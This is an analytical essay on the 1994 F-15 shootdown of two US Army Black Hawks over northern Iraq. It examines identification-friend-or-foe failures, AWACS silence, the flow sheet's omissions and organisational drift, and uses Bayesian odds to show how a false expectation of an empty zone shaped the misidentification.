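# The 1994 Black Hawk Shootdown and Mistaken Identification in Air Combat: Would AI Cues Correct or Confirm the Pilot's Expectation?

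## Air-to-air identification and what happened on 14 April 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died: 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turks, two Britons and a French officer. The weather was clear, the helicopters were doing nothing hostile, and both fighter pilots had flown past to look at them before turning back to fire. The lead pilot mistook them for Hinds, the Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew. It is the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the end of the Cold War, according to *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, a survey by the defence news site TWZ.

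The shootdown was a failure of combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral before firing on it.

### The no-fly zone and the aircraft in it

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Iraqi army put down a Kurdish revolt, and more than half a million Kurds fled into the mountains or towards Turkey and Iran. The UN Security Council demanded that the repression stop. The United States and its allies began a relief effort, Operation Provide Comfort, and set up a no-fly zone that closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft. The zone was dangerous. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein's legal analysis of the shootdown, lists Iraqi aircraft probing the zone, Iraqi fire-control radars pointing at coalition aircraft, and Iraqi forces firing on coalition personnel. The coalition had shot down an Iraqi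 MiG-23 and bombed anti-aircraft sites.

A typical day's flying involved 30 to 40 fighters. F-15s went in first, in pairs, to search the zone with radar and electronic checks and make sure it held no hostile aircraft. The pilots called this "sanitizing" the zone, and no other aircraft was supposed to enter until it was done. On 14 April Captain Eric Wickson was the lead pilot and Lieutenant Colonel Randy May was his wingman. May outranked Wickson and commanded the squadron, but in the air the lead pilot made the decisions.

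The Black Hawks belonged to an Army detachment at Diyarbakir in Turkey. They flew for the Military Coordination Center, the coalition's liaison office at Zakhu, just inside Iraq. They routinely carried supplies and officials and made visits to Kurdish villages. On this flight they were taking the center's new commander to meet Kurdish and UN representatives in Irbil and Salah ad Din, deeper in the zone than they usually flew.

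An AWACS, a large radar aircraft whose crew directed and informed other aircraft, circled over Turkey, slightly north of the zone. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the crew's roles. One controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. A senior director supervised both, under a mission crew commander. The AWACS also carried the Airborne Command Element, an officer who represented the air commander and had the authority to stop fighters from engaging. He answered to a Mission Director on the ground at Incirlik, the operation's main air base in Turkey.

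### Three ways to identify an aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system for identifying friendly aircraft. The fighter's interrogator transmits a coded signal at the target. A working transponder on the target automatically sends back a coded reply. The fighter's equipment checks the reply and, if it is valid, shows it on the pilot's display.

The questions come in several types, called modes. Mode I is a general code, one of 32, that many aircraft share. On that day it was 42 over Turkey and 52 inside the zone, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, a study by safety engineers. Mode II has 4,096 possible codes and picks out the individual aircraft. Mode IV is encrypted: both aircraft must carry compatible codes in their cryptographic equipment before a friendly reply can appear, so a valid Mode IV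 reply is very good evidence of a friend. (There is also a Mode III, which civilian aircraft use too, but the coalition did not use it in the zone.)

IFF can identify only friends. An aircraft that does not return a valid reply may be an enemy, but it may also be a friend whose transponder is broken or has the wrong code loaded, or whose signal is blocked by a mountain.

A pilot can also ask an AWACS crew, which knows more because it has its own radar and IFF interrogator, hears position reports by radio, and holds the day's flight schedule. The crew can still be unaware of an aircraft, because its radar loses low-flying helicopters when they enter a valley and the schedule lacks any flight that nobody entered.

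The remaining method is visual identification, in which the pilot flies close to the unknown aircraft to recognise it by eye. This requires no working equipment on the target and no help from anyone else, but the pilot must see the aircraft clearly, and recognising its type does not establish whose it is. The lead pilot conceded to GAO that the Hinds he believed he had seen might have been Syrian or Iranian.

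The three methods fail for different reasons, so each has a fair chance of exposing a mistake in another, and the rules in the zone relied on this. A pilot who got no electronic reply had to go and look. The Airspace Control Order, the standing rulebook for aircrews, also required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element as soon as possible. Officials told GAO that the order was meant to slow an engagement while headquarters checked. Leveson and colleagues give a similar account of the rules of engagement, which set out when a pilot may fire. They write that the drafters made these rules conservative because so many nations flew in the zone and because friendly fire had been common in the 1991 war.

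The F-15 pilots had time to proceed slowly. The Mission Director pointed out to GAO that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled, returned, and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel.

### From take-off to the second missile

The times below come from Stars and Stripes (1994), the newspaper of the US forces, which took its chronology from the official accident report. Only the time of the border crossing comes from Eflein, and it has been converted to match the others.

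| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:22 | The two Black Hawks leave Diyarbakir for Zakhu. |
| 10:12 | They radio the AWACS that they are crossing into Iraq, and land at Zakhu six minutes later. |
| 10:35 | The two F-15s take off from Incirlik. |
| 10:54 | The Black Hawks tell the AWACS that they are leaving Zakhu for Irbil. |
| 11:05 | The F-15s check in with the AWACS. Nobody mentions the helicopters. |
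| 11:12 | The Black Hawks enter mountains and fade from the AWACS screens. |
| 11:15 | The F-15s check in with the Airborne Command Element, who does not mention the helicopters either. |
| 11:20 | The F-15s enter the zone. Their radar finds a low, slow contact 40 nautical miles away. |
| 11:22 | The F-15s report the contact. The AWACS answers "clear there": nothing on its screens at that spot. |
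| 11:23 | Friendly IFF replies begin to appear, on and off, on the AWACS screens near the reported position. |
| 11:25 | The lead pilot, now 20 nautical miles away, reports again. A controller answers "hits there": he has a radar return. |
| 11:26 | The helicopters' IFF reply on the AWACS screens becomes continuous. |
| 11:28 | The lead pilot flies past and calls two Hinds. The wingman calls that he sees two helicopters. The AWACS acknowledges Hinds. |
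| 11:29 | The lead pilot reports that he is engaging and tells the wingman to arm. |
| 11:30 | From about four nautical miles the lead pilot fires a radar-guided missile, which hits the trailing helicopter seven seconds later. The wingman then destroys the leading one with a heat-seeking missile. |

Ten minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile launches, and two minutes between when the lead pilot sighted the helicopters and when he fired. The F-15s flew over the wreckage at 11:31. An hour later, the AWACS crew learned from a call from the ground that two Black Hawks were missing.

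The published accounts disagree on some of these times. Eflein's times are four hours earlier than those in Stars and Stripes, and other accounts' times are one hour earlier. These are the largest discrepancies but the least important, because gaps of whole hours almost certainly reflect different time zones. Small differences remain after adjusting for this. Some accounts put the border crossing nine minutes later than Eflein does, which is hard to reconcile with the Stars and Stripes chronology, in which the AWACS crew had already set up a symbol for the helicopters by 10:16. Some accounts put the call that the F-15s were engaging at 11:28, and others at 11:29.

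The accounts differ on the order of the electronic checks, which matters more. In Stars and Stripes, the lead pilot interrogated the contact and got a momentary friendly reply before he first reported to the AWACS. Leveson and colleagues describe only a Mode I check before that report, and place the Mode IV check and its brief friendly reply afterward. They also describe a last Mode I check just before the missile was fired, which the newspaper leaves out. The accounts disagree about which controller answered at 11:25. Stars and Stripes says it was the controller responsible for the zone, while Leveson and colleagues say it was the enroute controller.

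The National Interest's *Tragedy* reports that the lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and heard "Standby" and then "tally two", where "tally" means that a pilot has the target in sight. The lead pilot took this as agreement. The wingman has said that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. In *Tragedy*'s account, the announcement that they were engaging came after this exchange, but the officer who later heard the case against the wingman thought it more likely that it had come first.

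Some of these disagreements are easier to settle than others. Magnetic tape aboard the AWACS recorded what was on its screens, so the friendly replies from 11:23 onwards are among the best-established facts of the incident. But the lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit tape, as Leveson and colleagues note, and much of the account of what happened in his aircraft rests on testimony the pilots gave while under investigation. That account is therefore a reconstruction and may be wrong in places.

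### Prior odds and evidence

A pilot who meets an unknown aircraft already has some belief about who is likely to be there, and revises it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the aircraft is friendly before the pilot considers a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the aircraft is friendly divided by its probability if the aircraft is hostile. A ratio above 1 moves the odds towards friendly, and a ratio below 1 moves them towards hostile. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged.

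An example with invented numbers shows how a pilot's prior belief affects the meaning of a missing IFF reply. Suppose one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, and hostile aircraft never answer. The likelihood ratio of silence, friend to hostile, is then 0.1 divided by 1, or one tenth. A pilot who knows friendly helicopters are in the area might put the odds of a friend at 9 to 1. Silence lowers them to 9 to 10, a little under an even chance, which is still far too high to justify firing. A pilot who believes the zone is empty of friends might start at 1 to 9. The same silence lowers those odds to 1 to 90, or about a one per cent chance that the contact is friendly. Both pilots have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they reach different conclusions only because they started with different beliefs. If the second pilot's starting belief was false, reasoning correctly from the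 silence has made the error worse.

Odds of 1 to 90 that the aircraft is friendly are also hard to reverse. Raising them to even takes evidence that is 90 times more probable from a friend than from an enemy. A blurred shape that looks slightly more like a Black Hawk than a Hind, with a ratio of 2 or 3, raises them only to 1 to 45 or 1 to 30.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but its ratio has to allow for what the pilot already knows. Suppose the second pilot repeats the IFF query and again gets no reply. If friendly transponders miss replies at random, the second silence multiplies the odds by another one tenth. If a lasting fault causes the missed replies, a friend that was silent the first time will be silent every time. The ratio for the second silence is then 1, so the pilot learns nothing from it, though it may well feel like confirmation.

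Expectation enters the calculation through the prior odds, and there is nothing irrational in that. The rule counts it once, but a pilot who also reads an ambiguous shape as a Hind *because* he expects Hinds counts it twice, and will end up surer than the evidence allows. This is one form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes.

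### The inquiries and their outcomes

The Air Force convened an Accident Investigation Board under Major General James Andrus the day after the shootdown. In six weeks the board took testimony from 137 witnesses, tested the fighters' IFF equipment and filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk from various heights and distances. In his opinion, which GAO reprints in full, Andrus blamed a chain of events: guidance at the top of the task force was unclear, the staff had never properly fitted helicopter flights into the air plan, the AWACS crew did not warn the fighters, the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and the wingman did not say that he could not confirm the identification. Andrus also held that the lead pilot had fired within the rules of engagement. Eflein answers that if this is true, the rules may have been seriously deficient. GAO's 1997 review, which a House committee requested,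 did not overturn the chain of events but found three faults in the board's work. The board had not discussed the pilots' duty to report to the Airborne Command Element, it had repeated a mistaken claim that this officer had no power to intervene, and Andrus had wrongly attributed the missing Mode I reply to the code the helicopters were using.

The armed forces investigated 14 officers. Only Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS senior director, stood trial, and a court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty in June 1995. The wingman faced charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, which the Air Force dropped after his hearing. The hearing officer had reasoned that if the lead pilot announced the engagement before the wingman replied, the lead pilot had relieved him of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Ten officers, including both pilots, received letters of reprimand,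 admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. In August 1995 the Air Force Chief of Staff also disqualified both pilots from flying duty for three years and barred Wang and two other members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

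## Why the pilots expected no friendly helicopters and the AWACS did not correct them

Both F-15 pilots entered the no-fly zone believing that no friendly aircraft were ahead of them. The lead pilot testified at a later hearing, in a passage Eflein quotes, that he should not have met any because the Airspace Control Order required the fighters to go in first. He had not expected enemy aircraft either, because the AWACS crew had not warned him of any. When his radar detected something, either a friendly aircraft had violated the order or an Iraqi one had violated the no-fly zone, and both seemed unlikely.

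Based on the zone's history, a helicopter there was much more likely to be friendly than Iraqi. Coalition helicopters had made about 1,400 flights there in three years. Iraqi helicopters had made none since the ban began, according to press reports that Eflein cites, and the last Iraqi aircraft of any kind to cross the 36th parallel was a jet in January 1993. The task force's intelligence section had no sign of Hinds operating in northern Iraq. Most of the coalition's helicopter flights went no further than Zakhu, so the total overstates the traffic near Irbil, but a pilot who had these numbers in mind would still have started with odds strongly favoring a friendly helicopter. The lead pilot started with the opposite expectation because he was reasoning from a written rule, and nobody had told him that the helicopters did not follow it.

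### The rule, the exception and the schedule

The rule was clear, but Leveson and colleagues write that the task force had officially exempted the Army helicopters because they flew to Zakhu so often, and that nobody told the fighter pilots.

The testimony in Eflein describes an informal assumption rather than an official exception. Two officers of the helicopter detachment had never heard that they needed a fighter sweep. The AWACS senior director, the enroute controller and the Airborne Command Element all thought the rule did not apply to helicopters. The task force commander testified that in September 1993 he had barred helicopters from leaving the security zone (the smaller area around Zakhu that was closed to Iraqi troops) without AWACS coverage, and in November from flying at all without it. He never addressed fighter coverage, and he recalled that the helicopters used to fly on days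 when no other aircraft did. An exception for trips to Zakhu would not have covered a flight to Irbil, which lay outside the security zone, but the flight followed the commander's instructions because an AWACS was airborne.

The pilots' other guide was the Air Tasking Order, the schedule of the coalition's flights for the day. It mentioned the Black Hawks, but gave "as required" where other aircraft had times. Both pilots read the order before take-off, but in the cockpit they carried a flow sheet instead, a summary strapped to the knee. Whoever prepared the sheet had left out the helicopter line because it held nothing usable. The sheet gave the exact times at which every fixed-wing aircraft would take off, enter Iraq and refuel, so a pilot reading it would naturally assume it was complete.

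(Eflein writes that the order gave no IFF codes for the helicopters either. GAO, following the accident board, reports that their Mode II codes matched the ones in the day's order. The task force published two versions of the order, one for the Air Force units at Incirlik and one for the helicopter detachment, which may be the source of the contradiction.)

The missing flight times were readily available. The task force commander had approved the flight the day before, and the head of the Military Coordination Center telephoned a colonel on the task force staff about it that night, but the information went no further. The colonel who ran the Joint Operations Center, where the detachment sent its plans, testified that he knew of no way to tell the air component about a flight beyond the security zone. He also did not know that coordinating helicopters with fighters was his job. The operation's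 July 1991 plan had assigned that job to the commander of the ground forces. Those forces left that September, and nobody took over the task or revised the plan.

A working procedure for this problem already existed for United Nations helicopters. The Airspace Control Order provided for their flights to appear in plain language on the last page of the tasking order, and for late additions to be passed by word of mouth to the Mission Director, the AWACS and the fighters. Nobody thought to use it for Army helicopters. The wingman testified that the only friendly helicopters in his briefings were white UN helicopters and ones marked with a red cross.

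Some fighter pilots at the same base were better informed. The F-16 squadrons flew low in training and worried about colliding with helicopters, so they asked for the flight plans and received regular briefings. The lead pilot testified that the F-15 unit's intelligence officer had also asked, several times, for the plans of any friendly aircraft missing from the schedule, but had never received an answer. He also said that his squadron had earlier intercepted a Russian aircraft that was not on the flow sheet, although the task force staff had its flight plan. The pilots identified it correctly and complained loudly afterwards. This incident supports his complaint about the staff, but it also shows that his squadron had good reason to know that the flow sheet could omit friendly aircraft.

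The last chance to correct the pilots' expectation before they entered the zone came by radio. At 11:15 the lead pilot asked the Airborne Command Element whether he had any information to pass and was told no. Leveson and colleagues write that almost everyone involved had told the pilots repeatedly that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The testimony in Eflein supports a weaker claim, that the pilots took a series of omissions as assurance that no friendly helicopters were there.

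AWACS personnel did not routinely monitor the Black Hawk flights or tell other aircraft about them, as Andrus wrote in the opinion printed in GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, the paper edition of the 1997 review. Their silence was therefore almost as probable with friendly helicopters in the zone as without them, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the crews had announced every friendly aircraft, their silence would have been strong evidence of an empty zone. The flow sheet, the controllers and the Airborne Command Element also did not provide independent evidence. All three omitted the helicopters for much the same reason, which was that the people who managed the fighters did not think of Army helicopters as part of the operation, so the three omissions amounted to one.

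### What the AWACS crew had on its screens

The AWACS crew had arrived three days earlier and was on its first mission in the theatre. Its commander had flown once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified under Air Force regulations. The controller for the zone, a second lieutenant, had finished training in February and had never worked in an operational theatre. An instructor was aboard to supervise him but went to the back of the aircraft for a nap at about 11:00.

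Still, the AWACS crew knew about the helicopters. The enroute controller took their call at the border, and he and the senior director put friendly-helicopter symbols on their screens. They suspended the symbols when the helicopters landed at Zakhu. When the helicopter pilots radioed that they were leaving for Irbil, the enroute controller restored the symbols and told the senior director. The symbols also appeared on the screens of the mission crew commander and the Airborne Command Element.

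Leveson and colleagues write that after the helicopters' returns faded at 11:12, the computer kept moving their track across the display at the last known speed and direction, but without the letter H that had marked it as a helicopter. A surveillance officer noticed the loss and sent an attention arrow, a large blinking green pointer, to the senior director's screen. The senior director took no action, and the arrow disappeared automatically after a minute. At 11:21 the zone controller, believing that the helicopters had landed again, asked whether he could drop their symbols, and the senior director agreed. If Leveson and colleagues are right about the letter H, only an unlabelled track was left to drop. One minute later the lead pilot reported a low, slow contact in the mountains, and the zone controller answered "clear there".

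Eflein attributes this answer to the radio frequencies. The helicopters had stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way to and from the zone, while the F-15s were on the one for aircraft inside it. Each controller listened mainly to his own frequency, so the enroute controller, who had spoken to the helicopters, was poorly placed to hear the question the F-15s asked the zone controller. This explains much of the answer but cannot explain all of it, because the zone controller had just asked to remove the symbols of two friendly helicopters and so knew they had been flying. His reply, "Clear there", accurately described his screen but left out that it had recently shown friendly aircraft flying low and slow, and that they had disappeared from it without anyone finding out where they were.

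The accounts differ on why the helicopters were on that frequency. Their pilots testified that it was standard practice, since most of their flights turned round at Zakhu. According to Leveson and colleagues, the task force commander testified that staff had presented it to him as a safety measure. The F-15s used anti-jamming radios, which the helicopters generally lacked, so even on the zone frequency the helicopters could not have talked to them unless the F-15 pilots switched the anti-jamming mode off. The Airspace Control Order listed the types of aircraft for which fighter pilots should do this, but the list did not include Black Hawks. One of the two Black Hawks did have an anti-jamming radio, Eflein notes, but using it would have made it hard to talk to the other. If the choice of frequency was a safety measure, it protected the helicopters' link with the AWACS but left them unable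 to hear the F-15s.

From 11:23 the AWACS crew did not have to rely on memory, because friendly IFF replies from the helicopters appeared on their screens. According to GAO, the replies were intermittent but increasingly frequent for three minutes, then continuous for two. The crew therefore had about five minutes to see that the helicopters were friendly, ending at about the time the lead pilot reported two Hinds. During the last two minutes before the shootdown, the returns of the F-15s and the helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart.

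The second exchange, in which the lead pilot heard "hits there", fell inside that period. The code word for a friendly IFF reply was "paints", and Eflein argues that "paints there" may have been the correct answer. She is right to be cautious, because the replies were still intermittent and the tape records what was on the screens but not what anyone looked at. Andrus found no evidence that the four responsible members of the crew had recognised the friendly replies. If the lead pilot had heard "paints", he would have known that the AWACS had a friendly aircraft at that spot, but "hits" gave him the impression that its crew had also found something they could not identify.

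When the lead pilot reported two Hinds at 11:28, the zone controller answered "Copy, Hinds". The controller then asked the senior director, "Sir, are you listening to this?" The senior director said "Affirmative" and gave no guidance. "Copy" only acknowledges a message, and nobody on the AWACS could see the helicopters, so the reply added no evidence about what they were. But it repeated the pilot's own conclusion, and it came from a crew whose duties included identifying unknown contacts. By this time, to correct the pilot, someone would have had to remember what the screen had shown a minute or two earlier.

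Investigators later asked the AWACS crew who was responsible for tracking the helicopters. The mission crew commander said he did not know. The senior director said, "No one is responsible." Crew members also testified that once the pilots had identified the helicopters by eye, responsibility passed to the pilots.

The officer who first considered charges against the AWACS crew took a similar view. He advised against charging negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification was "an independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". This is hard to accept as a description of how the pilots reached their decision. The crew's error contributed to theirs, because before the pilots looked at the helicopters, the crew had told them nothing about friendly aircraft and had twice answered their reports without mentioning any.

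### The Airborne Command Element and the engagement of 7 April

One officer on the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, was responsible for considering the engagement as a whole. Pilots intercepting an unidentified aircraft were supposed to report to him, and to the AWACS crew only if he was unavailable. The F-15 pilots reported to the controllers and never called him.

The accident board's senior legal adviser told GAO that the board did not consider this significant, because the Airborne Command Element could hear the exchange anyway and did nothing. He added that calling the Command Element "may not have been common practice" by then.

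The board mistakenly claimed that this officer had no power to intervene. It relied on the witness who was worst placed to know, who had commanded the air component until a few days before the shootdown. His successor, the director of operations and a Mission Director all contradicted him, but the board did not include the testimony it had gathered from them. The director of operations said that he had delegated urgent decisions to the officers in this post, including whether to order every aircraft home. The written order of December 1993 made their direction final.

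The Airborne Command Element could stop an engagement if he spoke in time, but the pilots did not need his consent to fire. Leveson and colleagues fault the lead pilot for not waiting for him to approve the missiles, although Eflein finds that the rules required no clearance from anyone on the AWACS. Other operations were safer in this respect because fighters could not engage certain targets without permission. Over southern Iraq, they needed clearance from the AWACS before engaging fixed-wing aircraft, and over Bosnia pilots had to get permission by radio from a headquarters in Italy.

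A week earlier, on about 7 April, another Airborne Command Element officer had used this authority. He overheard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft that they thought was in the no-fly zone. He had determined that it was outside the zone, and he suspected that it was meant to lure the F-15s towards other aircraft or missiles. He told the pilots to stop, but they did not respond to several calls and turned back only when he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base. That evening several F-15 pilots, including the ones he had called off, asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations backed him, and at the next meeting of unit commanders he told the F-15 representative that the Airborne Command Element's word was final and that pilots must follow the Airspace Control Order.

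The accident board did not know of this instruction, which weakens any defence that the duty to report had lapsed. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the F-15 detachment at the time, was at the meeting. But officials said the whole fighter community knew about the episode and the guidance that followed.

GAO thought it difficult to say whether a direct call on 14 April would have saved the helicopters. The Airborne Command Element testified that when he heard the lead pilot identify Hinds, he began working on a plan in case the Iraqis had set a trap. He said he did not intervene because the pilots had not yet committed themselves to anything, and that their speed surprised him. So he had accepted the identification and was reasoning from it. The officer on 7 April had corrected his pilots because he had his own information about where the target was. On the 14th the officer's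 own information was a helicopter symbol that had been on his screen earlier that morning, and nothing prompted him to connect it with the contact. A call at 11:22 asking him who might be flying low and slow in that valley could have prompted him to make the connection, but a call at 11:28 announcing two Hinds probably would not have.

### Drift, missing feedback and broken rules

Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour and himself a victim of friendly fire, attributes the shootdown in his book on it to "practical drift", the gradual separation of what people do from what written procedures require. Planners write rules that fit together, but each unit adjusts the ones it finds awkward in daily work. These adjustments make sense locally, and because the units seldom depend closely on one another, nothing goes wrong for a long time. The adjustments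 become dangerous when the units do depend on one another, because each still assumes that the others are following the written rules or that some other unit is handling the matter.

Much of the evidence fits the drift explanation. For years the helicopters had flown ahead of the fighters and stayed on the enroute frequency, and AWACS crews had watched them do it. The crews stopped checking the helicopters' IFF at the border because they believed the requirement did not cover helicopters. Only the F-15 pilots still relied on the original rule. But drift is a gradual departure from a sound rule, and in some places no sound rule existed. The Airspace Control Order mentioned Army helicopters only in connection with keeping aircraft at different altitudes. The helicopters' flight times were missing from the fighters' schedule because the post responsible for including them disappeared in September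 1991, not because people gradually stopped adding them.

Leveson and colleagues handle these gaps better because their method starts from the conditions needed for safety. They treat the operation as a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below. For each level, they ask what condition it had to enforce, what the people there believed, and what feedback could have corrected that belief. The F-15 pilots had to know who was in the zone. Their picture of it was wrong, and the channels that could have corrected it were missing or did not connect. By this account, all the equipment worked as designed, except perhaps the IFF. Leveson returned to the case in *Engineering a Safer World*, in a chapter of more than sixty pages that examines the Airborne Command Element, the AWACS operators and the higher command in turn.

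The most telling evidence for this view predates the shootdown. In October 1993, six months earlier, the helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them far too often, and urgently asked for radios that could reach the fighters. The head of the Military Coordination Center testified that his helicopters sometimes had to release decoys and take cover behind terrain when their warning equipment showed an aircraft tracking them. The task force's operations officer was aboard on one such flight, yet the staff did not act on the feedback they had received.

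The Air Force's special task force, which involved more than 120 people, concluded instead that the shootdown did not point to a larger problem in the service. It found that two breakdowns in individual performance had contributed: the AWACS crew had failed to give an accurate air picture, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified their target. The operation's director of operations similarly blamed the two pilots' lack of training and discipline, and other officials also blamed rivalry and haste. Early in 1994, the air component had called a safety meeting after a series of discipline problems, including near-collisions, unsafe refuelling and unsafe take-offs.

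This view is strongest where a rule was clear, current and known to the person who broke it. The duty to report the intercept to the Airborne Command Element meets that test. The pilots had read the order, and the director of operations had repeated its message a week before. The AWACS crew's duty to identify unknown aircraft nearly meets it too. A controller could honestly believe that he wasn't responsible for Army helicopters, but he was still responsible for identifying the contact the fighters were asking about.

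Individual error is a much weaker explanation for the silence on the AWACS. At least four officers had the helicopters' symbols in front of them at some point that morning, and none of them spoke up. If each had a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of forgetting the helicopters, independent of the others, all four would forget on about one flight in 10,000. If they all believed the helicopters were someone else's concern, four silences would be about as likely as one. Even the F-15 pilots' indiscipline partly reflected decisions made higher up. The task force commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, partly to improve supervision. The general responsible had told him that none could be spared, but one was found after the shootdown.

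The expectation therefore came from the organisation, and the two pilots' flow sheet on 14 April would have omitted the helicopters however careful they were. They did, however, choose to act on that expectation without asking the Airborne Command Element. A more attentive controller might have saved the helicopters that morning, but the next F-15 pilots to enter the zone would have had the same flow sheet and also expected no friendly helicopters.

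### What the military changed

The commanders began making changes the next day. They put the Black Hawks' flight times into the Air Tasking Order, tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters and defined the AWACS's responsibilities more closely. They gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades so that pilots could recognise them from above. They also put an Air Force colonel in charge of only the air component, whose previous commander had held two other commands as well.

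The Air Force recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994. It increased their number from 28 to 40 by August 1996, and cut the time they spent away on temporary duty from 166 days a year to 135 in the first half of 1995. An Air Combat Command team made about 140 recommendations, most of which were complete or under way when it reported. A team from European Command visited the operation in mid-1994 and made more than 40 others. A second team returned in October 1995 and made another 166.

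The flight times were probably the easiest of these measures to provide, and the one that directly changes the pilot's prior odds. A pilot whose flow sheet shows two Black Hawks on their way to Irbil is like the better-informed pilot in the earlier example. A missing IFF reply leaves him unsure whether the helicopters are hostile, whereas it would make the other pilot almost certain that they are. He also has a reason to ask the AWACS crew specifically about the two Black Hawks.

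Commanders also began to require spoken confirmation that each aircraft had passed a Mode IV check before it entered the zone. The check finds a broken transponder or a wrong code while everyone still knows whose aircraft it is. A reply can still fail later if a mountain blocks the signal or the fighter's own equipment is faulty.

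## What the missing electronic reply proved

When the F-15 pilots picked up the helicopters on radar, they already believed no friendly aircraft were ahead of them. The electronic check was the first evidence that could have changed their minds. The two pilots queried the helicopters at least five times between them and reported one friendly reply, which lasted about a second.

### How a transponder replies

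US aircraft used an IFF standard called Mark XII. A 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, describes Mark XII signals in the chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. The fighter's interrogator points the same way as its radar and sends two short radio pulses. The gap between them sets the mode, with three microseconds for Mode I and five for Mode II. A transponder that receives the pair sends back a string of pulses that encodes a number. The interrogator's pulses contain no code, so an aircraft with the wrong Mode I code still replies. Whether the fighter pilot sees that reply depends on how he has set his equipment.

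In Mode IV, the query is encrypted, and the transponder replies only if the query is valid. This stops an enemy from finding friendly aircraft by sending his own queries. But a friendly aircraft with the wrong key loaded also stays silent, and the querying pilot cannot tell its silence from an enemy's.

Friendly pilots can also withhold a reply on purpose. Several experienced pilots told OTA that in Vietnam they had switched off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace because they feared a query would reveal their position.

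### What the pilots asked and what came back

The table combines Andrus's opinion, as GAO prints it, with the sequence in Leveson and colleagues. The wingman's last query comes only from The National Interest.

| Stage | Pilot | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact, about 40 nautical miles away | Lead | Mode I, code 52 | No reply |
| Soon afterwards | Lead | Mode IV | Friendly for about one second, then nothing for four or five |
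| After the second report to the AWACS | Lead | Modes I and IV | No reply to either |
| Time unclear | Wingman | Mode IV, once | No reply |
| Just before firing | Lead, and perhaps the wingman | Mode I (lead) | No reply to the lead pilot |

Even the number of queries is uncertain. Andrus counts two failed Mode IV attempts by the lead pilot after the brief reply, but the table has room for only one. The lead pilot described four attempts in his testimony on 23 April, and the board reported three of them. Andrus told GAO that the board included only the attempts it was certain of, because the testimony differed from what the lead pilot had said on the day of the shootdown.

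### The wrong code

Andrus blamed the Mode I silence on the helicopters' code, which was still 42, for Turkey, instead of 52, for the zone.

The Air Force's special task force later went through the settings that the lead pilot said he had used. It found that on two of his attempts the display should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. One of these was in the board's report. The other was the attempt the board had left out, and it is harder to explain, because by then the lead pilot was closer and the AWACS was receiving replies from the helicopters in both modes. GAO agreed with the task force that the wrong code should not have prevented a reply. (Leveson and colleagues present this as a dispute about Mode IV, but GAO's text is clear that it concerns Modes I and II.)

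This finding rests on the lead pilot's memory of his settings, because GAO had no cockpit recording to check it against. If he remembered them correctly, Andrus's explanation is wrong and something else kept the replies off the display. But Andrus may have been right if the pilot misremembered and his equipment was showing only replies with code 52.

The lead pilot's choice of modes also made a friendly reply less likely. The Airspace Control Order named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft in the zone, but he said in his preflight briefing that the pilots would use Modes I and IV. Mode I is convenient for a sweep because checking a Mode II reply requires a list of individual codes. But the helicopters had the right Mode II codes and the wrong Mode I code.

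Using the wrong code was also common practice. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code on inside the zone and that nobody had told them this was incorrect. A check for code 52 would therefore have missed most Army helicopters on most days. A Black Hawk was nearly as likely as a Hind to give no reply, so a missing reply had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The F-15 pilots could not have known this, because nobody had told them about the practice.

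### The unexplained Mode IV failure

A wrong Mode I code has no effect on Mode IV, so the missing Mode IV reply needs its own explanation. The accident board looked for one in the equipment. The pilots who had flown the same two F-15s just before and just after the shootdown reported no trouble with Modes I and IV. Tests a few days later found nothing wrong with the lead pilot's interrogator. The wingman's interrogator could send queries in all three modes but could not display the test set's Mode IV signals. Two Air Force laboratories then took the components apart and found no fault that would have mattered. One of the helicopters' transponders was destroyed. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working.

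If the wingman's equipment had the same fault on 14 April as on the test bench, his query could not have identified a friendly helicopter, so the lack of a reply was not evidence either way. Other pilots' experience with his aircraft makes it less likely that the fault was present that day, but does not rule it out.

Andrus offered five possible causes, alone or in combination:

- Both F-15 pilots selected the wrong mode.
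- Both F-15 interrogators mishandled the replies.
- Both helicopters had the wrong codes loaded.
- The helicopters were so close together that their replies garbled each other.
- Mountains blocked the signals.

The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the third because nothing in the board's report supported it. His superior agreed, but the wording stayed, and the board attached the commander's complaint to the report.

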